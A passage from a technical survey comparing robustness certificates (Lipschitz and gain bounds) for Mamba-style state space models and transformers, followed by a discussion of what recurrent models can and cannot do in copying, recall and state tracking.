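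Most of the slack comes from bounding each intermediate quantity separately and then combining their worst values. For example, the calculation multiplies the largest possible gate by the largest possible readout, even if no single input produces both. The local bound avoids this because it starts from values that occur together.

Layer normalization makes a bound for all inputs possible because it limits the values that enter a block. With 64 channels and no further scaling or offset, no component can exceed $\sqrt{63}\approx 7.9$ after normalization. But the certificates start after the normalization, and extending them to the block's raw input would make them much looser. The normalization amplified small changes, measured by their largest component, by a factor of at most 3.9 on real inputs but about 653 when all channels were equal, and a guarantee for all inputs has to allow for the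 second case. Humphries and Midgley do not combine the bounds for their blocks into one for the whole model. Multiplying the slopes of the two blocks and including the factor of 653 for each would give a bound of more than $10^{19}$.

The paper is a preprint, and its evidence is narrow, with one training run per model on a single day of trading data and attacks on four stretches of that day. The model with the limited timescale had learned something, since its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual returns, but it is far from a language model. Both models used the exact input term, not the one in the released Mamba code. The proof assistant Isabelle confirmed some of the supporting results, including that the state stays between $-M$ and $M$, but not the main theorem. Its proof is short enough to check by hand, so the main doubt is whether the measurements carry over to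 larger models.

### Mamba in predictive control

Model predictive control uses a model to forecast how a plant will respond over the next few steps, chooses the inputs with the best forecast, applies the first of them and repeats. Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026) used small Mamba networks for the forecasts in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*. In simulation, their controller stabilized an oscillator from all 100 random starting points, although one run oscillated more strongly before settling. It needed 0.018 seconds per decision, compared with 0.20 for a controller based on an LSTM, an older recurrent network. On a physical rig with two rotors, a controller using a 983-parameter model tracked the desired angles and took 0.038 of the 0.04 seconds available for each decision.

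The paper sketches why Mamba is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but does not prove that the closed loop is stable. The activation functions cause no difficulty, while the exponential function and the products are Lipschitz only when their arguments stay bounded. The sketch is meant as a first step toward applying an existing stability theorem, which requires the plant and the predictor to be Lipschitz and the prediction error to satisfy a proportional bound.

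The exponential is harmless because its argument $-\lambda\tau$ is never positive, so its slope is at most 1. The recurrence is harder to handle. Cevaal and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues' result that the state stays bounded, but this alone does not limit the state's sensitivity to the input. Their conclusion still holds because the controller's horizon is only 10 to 20 steps, and a fixed number of smooth operations on bounded inputs has a finite Lipschitz constant, though they do not calculate it. The theorem also requires an upper bound on the prediction error, which may be the greater obstacle because recorded data can't establish one for a physical plant.

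### Mamba-3 and the gated delta rule

Humphries and Midgley's theorem applies only when each $a(t)$ is a real number between 0 and 1. This excludes Mamba-3, whose complex-valued update rotates the state as it decays. They list extending the theorem to Mamba-3 as a next step.

A short calculation suggests that rotation by itself does not bring back the growth with length. Suppose the state turns by an angle $\omega\tau(t)$ in each step, with a fixed speed $\omega$. A change in timescale then alters the coefficient by at most $r = \sqrt{1+\omega^2/\lambda^2}$ times as much as the bound for the real case allows. Repeating the proof gives

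$$\eta + (1+r)\,M(e^\rho-1),$$

where $M$ and $\eta$ now refer to $B(t)u(t)/\lambda$. Without rotation, $r=1$ and the bound is the same as before. With $\omega = 10\lambda$, the term that contains $M$ is about 5.5 times larger. If the speed also depends on the input, another term appears, proportional to the change in speed divided by $\lambda$. A proof for Mamba-3 itself would also have to cover its own rule for adding the input.

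Models with a gated delta rule, such as Gated DeltaNet, are further from the theorem. Their state stores associations between keys and values, which are vectors computed from the input. At each step the model lets the whole state fade, erases part of what it has stored under the current key, and writes the new value there. If the values are single numbers, the state is a vector $s$ and the update is

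$$s(t) = \alpha(t)\Big(s(t-1) - \beta(t)\,\big(k(t)^\top s(t-1)\big)\,k(t)\Big) + \beta(t)\,v(t)\,k(t),$$

with a key $k$ of length 1, a value $v$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. No step can lengthen the state except by writing to it, so switching between coefficients is safe. The difficulty is that the model chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. In a Mamba cell, a small timescale means little forgetting and also little writing, and the whole proof depends on this link.

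Without the link, the state can grow without limit. Let $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $v=1$, and suppose every key is perpendicular to the current state. Then there is nothing to erase, and each step adds 1 to the state's squared length, so its length reaches 100 after 10,000 steps. If $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.999, the length stays below 22.4. The extra term in the difference between two runs grows with the state, so a bound in the style of Humphries and Midgley would need an upper limit on $\alpha$, which would force the model to forget at a minimum rate.

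## How do the certificates compare with those for attention?

In a linear core, fixed matrices determine how much of an old input reaches the present. Mamba computes some of its coefficients from the input, which adds the extra term that complicates its bounds. Attention goes further, because every coefficient that links two positions comes from the input. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one attention head computes

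$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,W_v\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top W_s\,x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^\top W_s\,x_k)},$$

where $W_v$ (the value matrix) and $W_s$ (the score matrix) are fixed after training. In language models, the sums run only over position $i$ and earlier ones. The formula on the right is called the softmax.

### Two tokens are enough to break the bound

Suppose each token is a single number and both matrices equal 1. If $x_1 = 0$, both of its scores are zero, so $y_1$ is the average of the two tokens, which is 5 when $x_2 = 10$. Raising $x_1$ to 0.1 raises the second token's score to 1 and its weight from 0.5 to 0.73, so $y_1$ rises to 7.32. The change in $y_1$ is 23 times the change in $x_1$. With $x_2 = 100$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to just 0.01 moves $y_1$ from 50 to 73.1, which is about 2,300 times the change in $x_1$.

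The derivative explains the pattern:

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1}\bigg|_{x_1=0} = \frac12 + \frac{x_2^2}{4}.$$

The $\frac12$ comes from $x_1$ having weight one half in the average. The other term comes from the change in the weights. The score changes at rate $x_2$, the softmax weight changes at a quarter of that rate, and the output changes by $x_2$ times the change in weight, which gives $x_2^2/4$. Since $x_2$ can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs.

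*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for any number of tokens and heads and for every $p$-norm, provided the weight matrices are not zero. The proof also sets one token to zero, and the derivative then grows with the variance of the tokens. Adding constant offsets to the queries and keys, the two vectors whose product gives the score, doesn't prevent this. The problem comes from the two multiplications around the softmax, one that forms the scores and one that applies the attention weights. The softmax itself never passes on more than half of a change in the scores, as *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows for all $p$-norms.

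Attention has a finite L2 gain if it is limited to a fixed window of $n$ steps. Each output is an average of at most $n$ values, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, and summing over time gives a gain of at most $\sqrt n\,\|W_v\|$. For example, an attention layer with a window of 100 steps and $\|W_v\| = 0.01$ has a gain of at most 0.1, so by the small-gain theorem, it could control a stable plant of gain 9. Like the earlier example $u\sin(u)$, attention can have a small gain without a Lipschitz bound.

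Gated SSM blocks lose their Lipschitz bound for a similar reason, since a gate also multiplies one function of the input by another. The slope of a gated linear unit grows in proportion to the input. In attention, the slope grows with the square of the input because the score is already a product of two tokens, and the slope of a Mamba layer without normalization grows at the same rate. A designer can remove the gate from an SSM and still have a linear core that carries information along the sequence, whereas attention uses its products to determine which information moves where.

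### Ordinary attention on bounded inputs

Attention does have a Lipschitz bound if every token vector has norm at most some radius $R$. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this assumption is not very restrictive in practice because the input space is finite. The input space is finite for text, but this only guarantees that some bound exists, and the size of the bound determines what one can certify.

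Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for one head and $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant in the energy norm is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_v\|\,\sqrt{\|W_s\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

For masked attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the $4n+1$ in the bound becomes $n+1$. Both bounds grow with the square root of the sequence length.

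This growth can actually occur in attention. If all $n$ tokens put their whole attention weight on the same token, a change of size $\delta$ in that token appears in full in all $n$ outputs, and the combined output change has energy norm $\sqrt n\,\delta$. Castin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, proportional to $\sqrt n$, for sequences that are not astronomically long. In a stable linear core, a changed input also reaches every later output, but its effect fades, so the gain has a bound that doesn't depend on length.

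The constant in front is less certain. For $\|W_v\| = 1$, $\|W_s\|R^2 = 100$ and 1,000 tokens, the upper bound is about 11,000, while the lower bound of Castin and colleagues is at most 32. The true value lies between these bounds, and inputs like the two-token example show that it must grow to some extent with $R^2$.

They also give a bound that doesn't depend on $n$ at all:

$$\|W_v\|\,\big(1+3\|W_s\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|W_s\|R^2}.$$

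When $\|W_s\|R^2 = 1$, this bound is about 30, and it is tighter than the other formula for sequences of 59 tokens or more. But Castin and colleagues estimate that a closely related quantity, which can't exceed $\|W_s\|R^2$, is between 100 and 1,000 in the trained language models BERT and GPT-2. When $\|W_s\|R^2 = 100$, the bound is already about $10^{89}$.

On extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the steepest slope of individual layers in the two models, computed at each input, grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. Going from 10 to 100 tokens raised it about 1.8 times, whereas growth like $\sqrt n$ would have raised it 3.2 times. On inputs built to make the slope as steep as possible, it grew like $\sqrt n$. Trained GPT-2 was an exception, because its slope sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text, apparently because tokens in longer extracts were larger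 after normalization. The measurements on real text describe typical inputs and don't give an upper bound for the worst one.

Transformers satisfy the assumption about $R$ because a normalization step before each attention layer rescales every token. Humphries and Midgley rely on the same rescaling for Mamba blocks, with the same drawback. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding normalization and attention together using their formula with $R=1$, but this leaves out the normalization's own slope, which can reach about 316, as noted earlier.

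Depth makes the bound much larger. With $\|W_s\|R^2 = 100$ and 1,000 tokens, the bound for one masked layer is about 5,500. For twelve such layers with skip connections, the depth of BERT and GPT-2, the product of the layer bounds is about $10^{45}$, even without the normalization and feedforward networks between the attention layers. Using several heads raises the bound further, because it is then a weighted sum of the bounds for each head.

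### Changing the attention formula

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem with L2 attention, where the score is minus the squared distance between one token's query and the other's key, up to a scaling factor. In the two-token example, the scores become $0$ for the token itself and $-(x_1-x_2)^2$ for the other. A distant token now gets almost no weight, so its distance no longer matters, and $y_1$ never changes more than about 1.3 times as fast as $x_1$.

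This works only if queries and keys use the same matrix. Otherwise a token's query can lie exactly halfway between its own key and the key of a distant token. The two tokens then get equal weight, and a small change shifts weight between them even though they are far apart, as before.

Many distant tokens can still matter together, because their small weights add up. The Lipschitz bound of L2 attention therefore grows with the sequence length $n$, like $\log n$ if we measure changes by their largest component and like $\sqrt n\log n$ in the energy norm. The bound holds for inputs of any magnitude.

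LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, replaces more of the architecture. According to Brau and colleagues, it scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between them, keeps only the mean subtraction from layer normalization, and gives the skip connections adjustable weights. But its weight matrices can still grow during training, and the bound grows with them. *ROAD* (2026), an image-generation method, has a similar limitation. It bounds a transformer component with cosine attention and $B$ blocks by scaling each block's contribution by $1/B$. Since $(1+t/B)^B \le e^t$, the bound at initialization stays below a fixed constant for every depth, but training then changes the scaling and the weights.

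### Enforcing a bound throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the bound valid after every training step. They measure a change to a sequence by its largest token, where the size of a token is the root mean square (RMS) of its components. Their transformer differs from an ordinary one in several ways:

- A skip connection around a block in a network with $N$ layers computes $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$. If the block has Lipschitz bound 1, so does the result, whereas adding the block's full output to $x$ could double a change.
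- The attention scores are divided by the dimension $d$ of the queries and keys, where ordinary transformers divide by $\sqrt d$. Together with a factor of $1/3$ on the output, this gives attention a Lipschitz bound of 1, provided that no query, key or value has an RMS above 1.
- There is no layer normalization. The embeddings have an RMS of at most 1, and after each training step the program reduces the norm of any weight matrix that exceeds a limit $\sigma_{\max}$.

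When $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, no signal inside the network exceeds an RMS of 1, so the bound for attention applies in every layer. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is larger, the signals may grow, and attention can become steeper as they do.

On the works of Shakespeare this succeeded. A model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, which Newhouse and colleagues admit may not have been tuned carefully. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet, starting from a heavily optimized baseline:

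| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$, not enforced | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| $\sigma_{\max}=1$ | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| $\sigma_{\max}=8$, best of three methods | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| $\sigma_{\max}=16$ | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with bound 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to a choice among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that caught up with the baseline needed four times as much text, and its bound is useless because a margin of 10 between two scores would give a certified radius of about $10^{-263}$, far below any rounding error.

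The bound of $10^{264}$ is probably far larger than the trained network's true slope. With $\sigma_{\max}=16$, the two matrices of a feedforward block can amplify a signal by up to $16\times16=256$. The calculation assumes that every block amplifies its input as much as possible, and it uses the resulting signal sizes to bound the next attention layer. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Small signals don't prove that the slope is small, but they show that the network operates far from the worst case the bound assumes. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods of calculation to future work.

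Even the bound of 10 is too weak to certify text. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, about as many as GPT-2's. A change of RMS size $\delta$ to one input token can then change the vector of scores by up to $10\delta$ in RMS, or about $2{,}240\,\delta$ in length. The bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same only if its margin is more than $\sqrt2$ times that length. Swapping a token for one with a perpendicular embedding gives $\delta \approx 1.4$, so the margin would have to be about 4,500, whereas the largest value that Newhouse and colleagues recorded inside this model was 14.

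The weight limits did help with training: the models trained stably without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards, while the same architecture diverged without the limits. Brau and colleagues likewise see Lipschitz transformers as better suited to stable training than to certification. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) refers to a substantial body of work on certified robustness for transformers, especially in vision. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

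Size alone does not prevent certification. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 1. At a radius of 1 on the ImageNet collection, they raised the share of images with a certified correct prediction by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. Their network contains no attention and instead moves information between positions by shifting parts of the image. It also multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices. Neither operation can enlarge a change. A shift along a sequence is a linear core with gain 1, like the ten-step chain of states described earlier. The largest of these certified networks therefore mixes positions with a fixed linear map, as an SSM does.

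### Like with like

The table sets the guarantees side by side. The last column gives the largest model for which the named works provide a bound.

| Model | Inputs covered | Norm | Growth with length and depth | Known looseness | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear time-invariant SSM (L2RU, LipSSM) | All of finite energy, from zero initial state | Energy | None with length; the total for all layers is fixed in advance | None for a linear core; trained LipSSMs had measured slopes 1.7 to 9 times below the bound | About 7,000 parameters (L2RU) |
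| Selective SSM (Humphries and Midgley) | All, measured after a block's normalization | Largest component at any step | None with length; covers one block at a time | 300,000 to 3 million times the slopes that attacks found | Blocks of a small two-block model |
| Ordinary attention (Castin and colleagues) | Tokens no longer than $R$ | Energy | $\sqrt n$; layers multiply | Correct growth with $n$, but possibly hundreds of times too large | One layer |
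| L2 attention (Kim and colleagues) | All | Energy | $\sqrt n\log n$; layers multiply | Experiments suggest that the growth is about right | One layer |
| Transformer with limited weights (Newhouse and colleagues) | Embeddings with RMS at most 1 | RMS of the largest token | None with length; steep with depth if $\sigma_{\max}>1$ | Unknown, probably enormous at $10^{264}$ | 145 million parameters |

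The bounds can be compared directly only if they use the same norm. Newhouse and colleagues' bound doesn't grow with length because their norm measures only the token that changes most. If changing one token alters all $n$ outputs equally, the energy norm of the output change is $\sqrt n$ times the change in any one output. With inputs and outputs of the same width, their bound of 10 becomes $10\sqrt n$ in the energy norm, or 320 for 1,024 tokens. An SSM with an energy bound of 10 keeps that bound at every length.

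The fairer norm depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ tokens by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and we care only about the last output. The energy norm of this attack is $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, so the SSM's certificate limits the change in that output to $10\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, while the transformer's limits it to $10\varepsilon$. For a linear core with one channel, the bound corresponding to the transformer's is the $\ell_1$ norm of the core's response to a pulse, which is also independent of length. If the attacker changes a single token and the entire output sequence matters, as it does for a controller, the energy bound is the stronger guarantee.

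Linear time-invariant SSMs have the best certificates in theory, because they need no limit on the input, their bounds don't grow with length, and the bound for each linear core is exact. But the largest certified transformer is about 20,000 times the size of the largest certified SSM, and Barbara and colleagues note that gain-bounded SSMs have yet to be tested at scale. No one can tell from these results whether an SSM with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 would predict text better than the transformer, which scored 21.2%.

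The two approaches can also be combined. Barbara and colleagues mention transformers among the networks that could serve as the nonlinear part $\varphi$ of an R2DN. Because $\varphi$ needs a Lipschitz bound of 1, ordinary attention doesn't qualify, but the version with $\sigma_{\max}=1$ could. The attention would operate over parts of the signal within one time step, while the linear part carries information from step to step.

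### Certificates around one input

If a certificate only has to hold near one input, attention's main handicap disappears, because the tokens have known sizes.

Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with an interval guaranteed to contain it. In the two-token example, let $x_1$ lie within 0.01 of 0 and $x_2$ within 0.01 of 10. The two scores then differ by at most about 0.1, so the weight of the second token is between 0.475 and 0.525. Averaging with these weights gives a certified range for $y_1$ of 4.74 to 5.26. This is almost exactly the true range for these inputs, even though the layer has no global bound.

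Larger attention layers are harder to certify. Suppose 100 tokens all have the value 1, and each weight is known only to lie between 0.008 and 0.012. The weighted average must be 1 because the weights sum to one, but a program that adds up the intervals separately doesn't use that constraint and gets a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Linear bound propagation narrows such ranges by bounding every quantity above and below with linear functions of the input, so that related errors can cancel. But a product of two uncertain quantities is not linear, so each one still needs an approximation. Unmasked attention over 1,000 tokens has a million scores per head, each built from such products, and the errors pass on to the next layer.

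Linear bounds are exact for a linear core. If each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the output of a single-channel core can change by up to $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of its pulse response on a long enough sequence, and linear bounds give this value. Only the activation functions need approximations.

Plain intervals can still give far too loose a bound if a program pushes them through the recurrence step by step. For example, an LRU mode with eigenvalue $0.99\,e^{0.1i}$ shrinks its state by 1% and rotates it slightly at each step. A program that stores separate intervals for the real and imaginary parts encloses the state in a square. After each rotation, it must enclose the tilted square in a new upright one with sides 9.5% longer. Even with the 1% decay, the sides grow more than 3,000-fold in 100 steps, although the true uncertainty shrinks to 37% of its original size.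 Enclosing the state in a disc solves this, because a disc keeps its shape when rotated. But treating each mode separately still ignores cancellation between modes, as does adding up the peaks of their frequency responses.

Selective SSMs fall in between because their coefficients are uncertain but known approximately near a given input. Humphries and Midgley's local bounds are at most 12.7 times the slopes found by attacks, which suggests that these models also lose most of their disadvantage near a given input.

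Randomized smoothing ignores the architecture altogether. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This works equally well for a transformer and an SSM. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original model, and it holds only with a chosen confidence because one has to estimate $p$ from samples. If 1,000 runs all agree, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about $2.5\sigma$. Even 100,000 unanimous runs raise it only to $3.8\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius, but the model must still recognize the input through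 it. An SSM's only built-in advantage here is the cost of each run, which grows in proportion to the length of the sequence and not with its square.

For a single prediction on a stored text, a linear time-invariant SSM is easier to bound tightly than a transformer, but this is now feasible for transformers too. The SSM still has a larger advantage when inputs keep arriving and decisions must be made quickly, because a bound built into the model requires no verification while it runs. Brau and colleagues consider even the faster, approximate verification methods too slow for systems with soft real-time limits, and smoothing requires running the model many times per decision.

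## What can transformers do that linear recurrent models cannot?

A recurrent model's state stays the same size however long the input is. This keeps the computation per step constant but limits how much of the input the model can reproduce later. The limit applies to every recurrent model, linear or nonlinear, certified or not.

### Counting states

Suppose the state takes up $b$ bits of computer memory, so it has at most $2^b$ possible values. Once the model has read its input, everything it writes depends only on the state at that point, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different continuations. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens, there are $D^L$ strings of length $L$. If all of them are equally likely, the model copies the string correctly with probability at most

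$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound and considers a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, which holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for 2,050 tokens. At 2,051 tokens, the probability of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 42,000, and each further token divides that limit by 50,000.

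Transformers avoid this limit because they keep a key and a value for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies its input. It takes the last $n$ tokens it has written, uses attention to find the same $n$ tokens in the input, and outputs the token that follows them there. Copying can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the input. For random strings, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$, which is less than 1 in 100 million for an input of $L=1{,}000$ tokens, a vocabulary of $D=50{,}000$ and $n=3$.

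In practice, recurrent models have difficulty copying strings long before their memory is full. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. Limited memory doesn't explain this gap, because 300 letters contain only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 44 32-bit numbers. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer than that. A transformer with a suitable positional encoding copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

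The same weakness appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba and Pythia models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models generally predicted text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size.

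Performance depends heavily on whether the question comes before or after the text. In another test, models had to find a given run of letters in a string and output what came after it. When the run came first, Mamba could scan for it and ignore everything else, and it handled strings much longer than those in training. It did poorly beyond the training length when the run came last, because it had to store the whole string.

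### Recall in ordinary text

Predicting ordinary text requires recall, just as copying random letters does. If an article mentions "Tim Rice" once, a good model should predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of recall using pairs of tokens that were rare in the training data but had already appeared earlier in the same text. The second tokens in these repeated pairs made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted, on average, for 82% of the gap between transformers and the alternative models.

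The table gives the perplexity of some of their smaller models, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. A perplexity of 11 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 11 equally likely ones.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.0 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.6 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
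| RWKV | 169 million | 11.6 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Long convolution | 128 million | 17.0 | 25.6 | 16.5 |

Hyena and RWKV, which combine fixed filters with gates, matched attention everywhere except on the repeated pairs. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on these pairs than a transformer with 70 million.

The last row is the most relevant to certification because its model is the closest of the four to L2RU or LipSSM. It has no gates, and its long convolution applies a fixed filter to the sequence, as a linear core does. This model did worse than the others on all kinds of tokens, and seeing a rare pair once seems to have helped it very little when the pair appeared again.

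### Choosing what to store

In a linear core, an input that arrived $j$ steps ago contributes $A^jB$ times its value to the state. This contribution depends on the input and its age, but not on the rest of the sequence. The selective-copying task exposes this limitation by requiring the model to remember a few tokens scattered at random among filler tokens, then repeat them in order.

For example, let the tokens be digits and let the state be a single number. The model could store a new digit by dividing the state by 10 and adding the digit. An earlier layer can recognize fillers and turn them into zeros. Suppose the sequence is 7, filler, filler, 3, filler. With fixed coefficients, the state goes through the values

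$$7,\quad 0.7,\quad 0.07,\quad 3.007,\quad 0.3007.$$

Each filler takes up a decimal place even though it doesn't need to be stored. Ten digits among a thousand fillers would need about a thousand decimal places, but a 64-bit number has about 16. A larger state or a slower decay helps, but the core must still record when each digit arrived.

A selective layer can leave the state unchanged at every filler. The values are then 7, 7, 7, 3.7 and 3.7, and the result is the same however many fillers there are. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao compared both kinds of layer inside the same block. The model's accuracy on selective copying was 56.4% with the fixed coefficients of S4 and 99.8% with the selective layer.

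After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba could also recall a single pair perfectly in sequences of about a million tokens. Arora and colleagues explain that such tests can mislead because they contain one question and a small vocabulary (16 tokens in Mamba's case), whereas ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. Selectivity helps a model use its memory well but does not remove the counting limit.

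Fixed coefficients don't rule out this kind of recall in principle. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that some SSM answers every input of a single-question recall task correctly. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the state may be large enough for the sequences in question. *Geometric SSM* (2025) proposes time-invariant models for selective tasks and points out that a single Mamba layer can't recognize a cue of several consecutive tokens, because it computes its coefficients from the current input alone. But a linear core treats every input the same way regardless of its neighbours, so any model built on one needs a nonlinear part to select inputs. If that part is a gate that multiplies two signals, the Lipschitz bound no longer holds.

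This is the central difficulty for certified language models. The cores with exact bounds have fixed coefficients, and the most similar language model in Arora and colleagues' tests performed by far the worst. Selective models and attention do much better, but they are much harder to bound.

### Keeping track of changes

Suppose five balls lie under five cups, and a text lists the swaps someone makes between cups. To say where ball 5 ends up, a reader has to update the arrangement after every swap. This is called state tracking, and similar problems arise in following a chess game or working out what a program does. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that common recurrent models are no better at state tracking than transformers, even though they have a state to update.

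Merrill and colleagues prove that SSMs with a fixed or diagonal state matrix, including S4 and Mamba, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Earlier work had shown the same for transformers. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, where each gate can count how many of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The proof writes the SSM's state as a sum of terms that contain products of state matrices. TC⁰ circuits can compute these products because they are powers of a single matrix when the state matrix is fixed, and products of ordinary numbers when it is diagonal.

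Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is outside TC⁰ if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. In that case, no transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can do it for texts of every length in a single pass through the network, assuming that numerical precision grows only logarithmically with length. But a model that writes down the arrangement after each swap can use its own text as a record.

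Merrill and colleagues also trained models on a closely related problem. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and the transformer needed at least as many as the other two. An ordinary recurrent network and an SSM whose full state matrix depended on the input each solved the problem with one layer at every length. Transformers therefore have no advantage in state tracking, and designers can make recurrent models capable of it by changing how they update their state.

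Many linear models cannot solve even the much easier problem of parity, where the answer is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a linear recurrent model of finite precision can compute parity at all lengths only if some input gives a state matrix a negative or complex eigenvalue. Mamba does not meet this condition, because its coefficients are all between 0 and 1. If the input consists only of ones, each state moves steadily towards a limit, until finite precision makes the states for odd and even numbers of ones indistinguishable.

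A linear recurrent model can track the parity of a bit string with a single number $x$ if the coefficient of $x$ can be negative. The model replaces $x$ with $1-x$ when the bit is 1, which is a coefficient of −1, and leaves $x$ unchanged when the bit is 0, which is a coefficient of 1. The LRU's complex eigenvalues are not enough on their own, because they rotate the state by the same angle whether the bit is 0 or 1. A contraction certificate also rules out coefficients of ±1, because they are on the edge of stability.

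The delta rule can go further with a similar change. It multiplies the part of the state that points along the current key $k$ by $1-\beta$. In the version described earlier, $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, the update can reverse that part of the state, which makes it a reflection. For $\beta=2$ and $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the state matrix is

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

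which swaps the two components. A model can thus follow the swaps of the cups directly, and since a reflection preserves length, the update never makes the old state larger.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that models whose state matrices are products of several such updates can recognize every regular language, meaning every pattern a finite-state machine can recognize. In their experiments, changing the range of the coefficients from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] raised a diagonal model's score on parity from chance to perfect. They trained it on strings of up to 40 bits and tested it on strings of up to 256. Modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted text about as well as the originals.

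Mamba-3 uses rotations whose angle depends on the input, so it can compute parity by rotating 180° for every one and 0° for every zero. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3* that the model scored 100 on parity, 98.5 on modular arithmetic and 87.8 on modular arithmetic with brackets, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9, 47.8 and 0.9. A gated delta-rule model with negative eigenvalues did slightly better than Mamba-3, with 100, 99.3 and 93.5. Rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, but swaps do not. Lahoti and colleagues claim only the easier kind of state tracking for Mamba-3, where order does not matter.

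The most direct solution is a nonlinear recurrence, which applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step. Merrill and colleagues prove that one such layer can recognize any regular language. It can't use the parallel scan, although ParaRNN's Newton iterations can replace the scan in some models. Barbara and colleagues give as a reason for continued interest in nonlinear recurrent models that small ones can solve state-tracking and recall tasks that large linear ones can't.

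### Transformers and recurrent models at equal size

The recall results above date from 2023 and early 2024, and recurrent models have improved since. Lahoti and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3 at four sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of text, using the same training procedure and sequences of about 2,000 tokens.

Recurrent models have caught up with transformers on general language tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the transformer averaged 55.4% accuracy on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 56.4% for Mamba-3. Mamba-3's MIMO variant, which does more computation per step with the same size of state, reached 57.6%. It beat the transformer at all four model sizes, though by only 0.7 points at the smallest. Mamba-3's own designers ran these tests, and differences of less than a point may not mean much.

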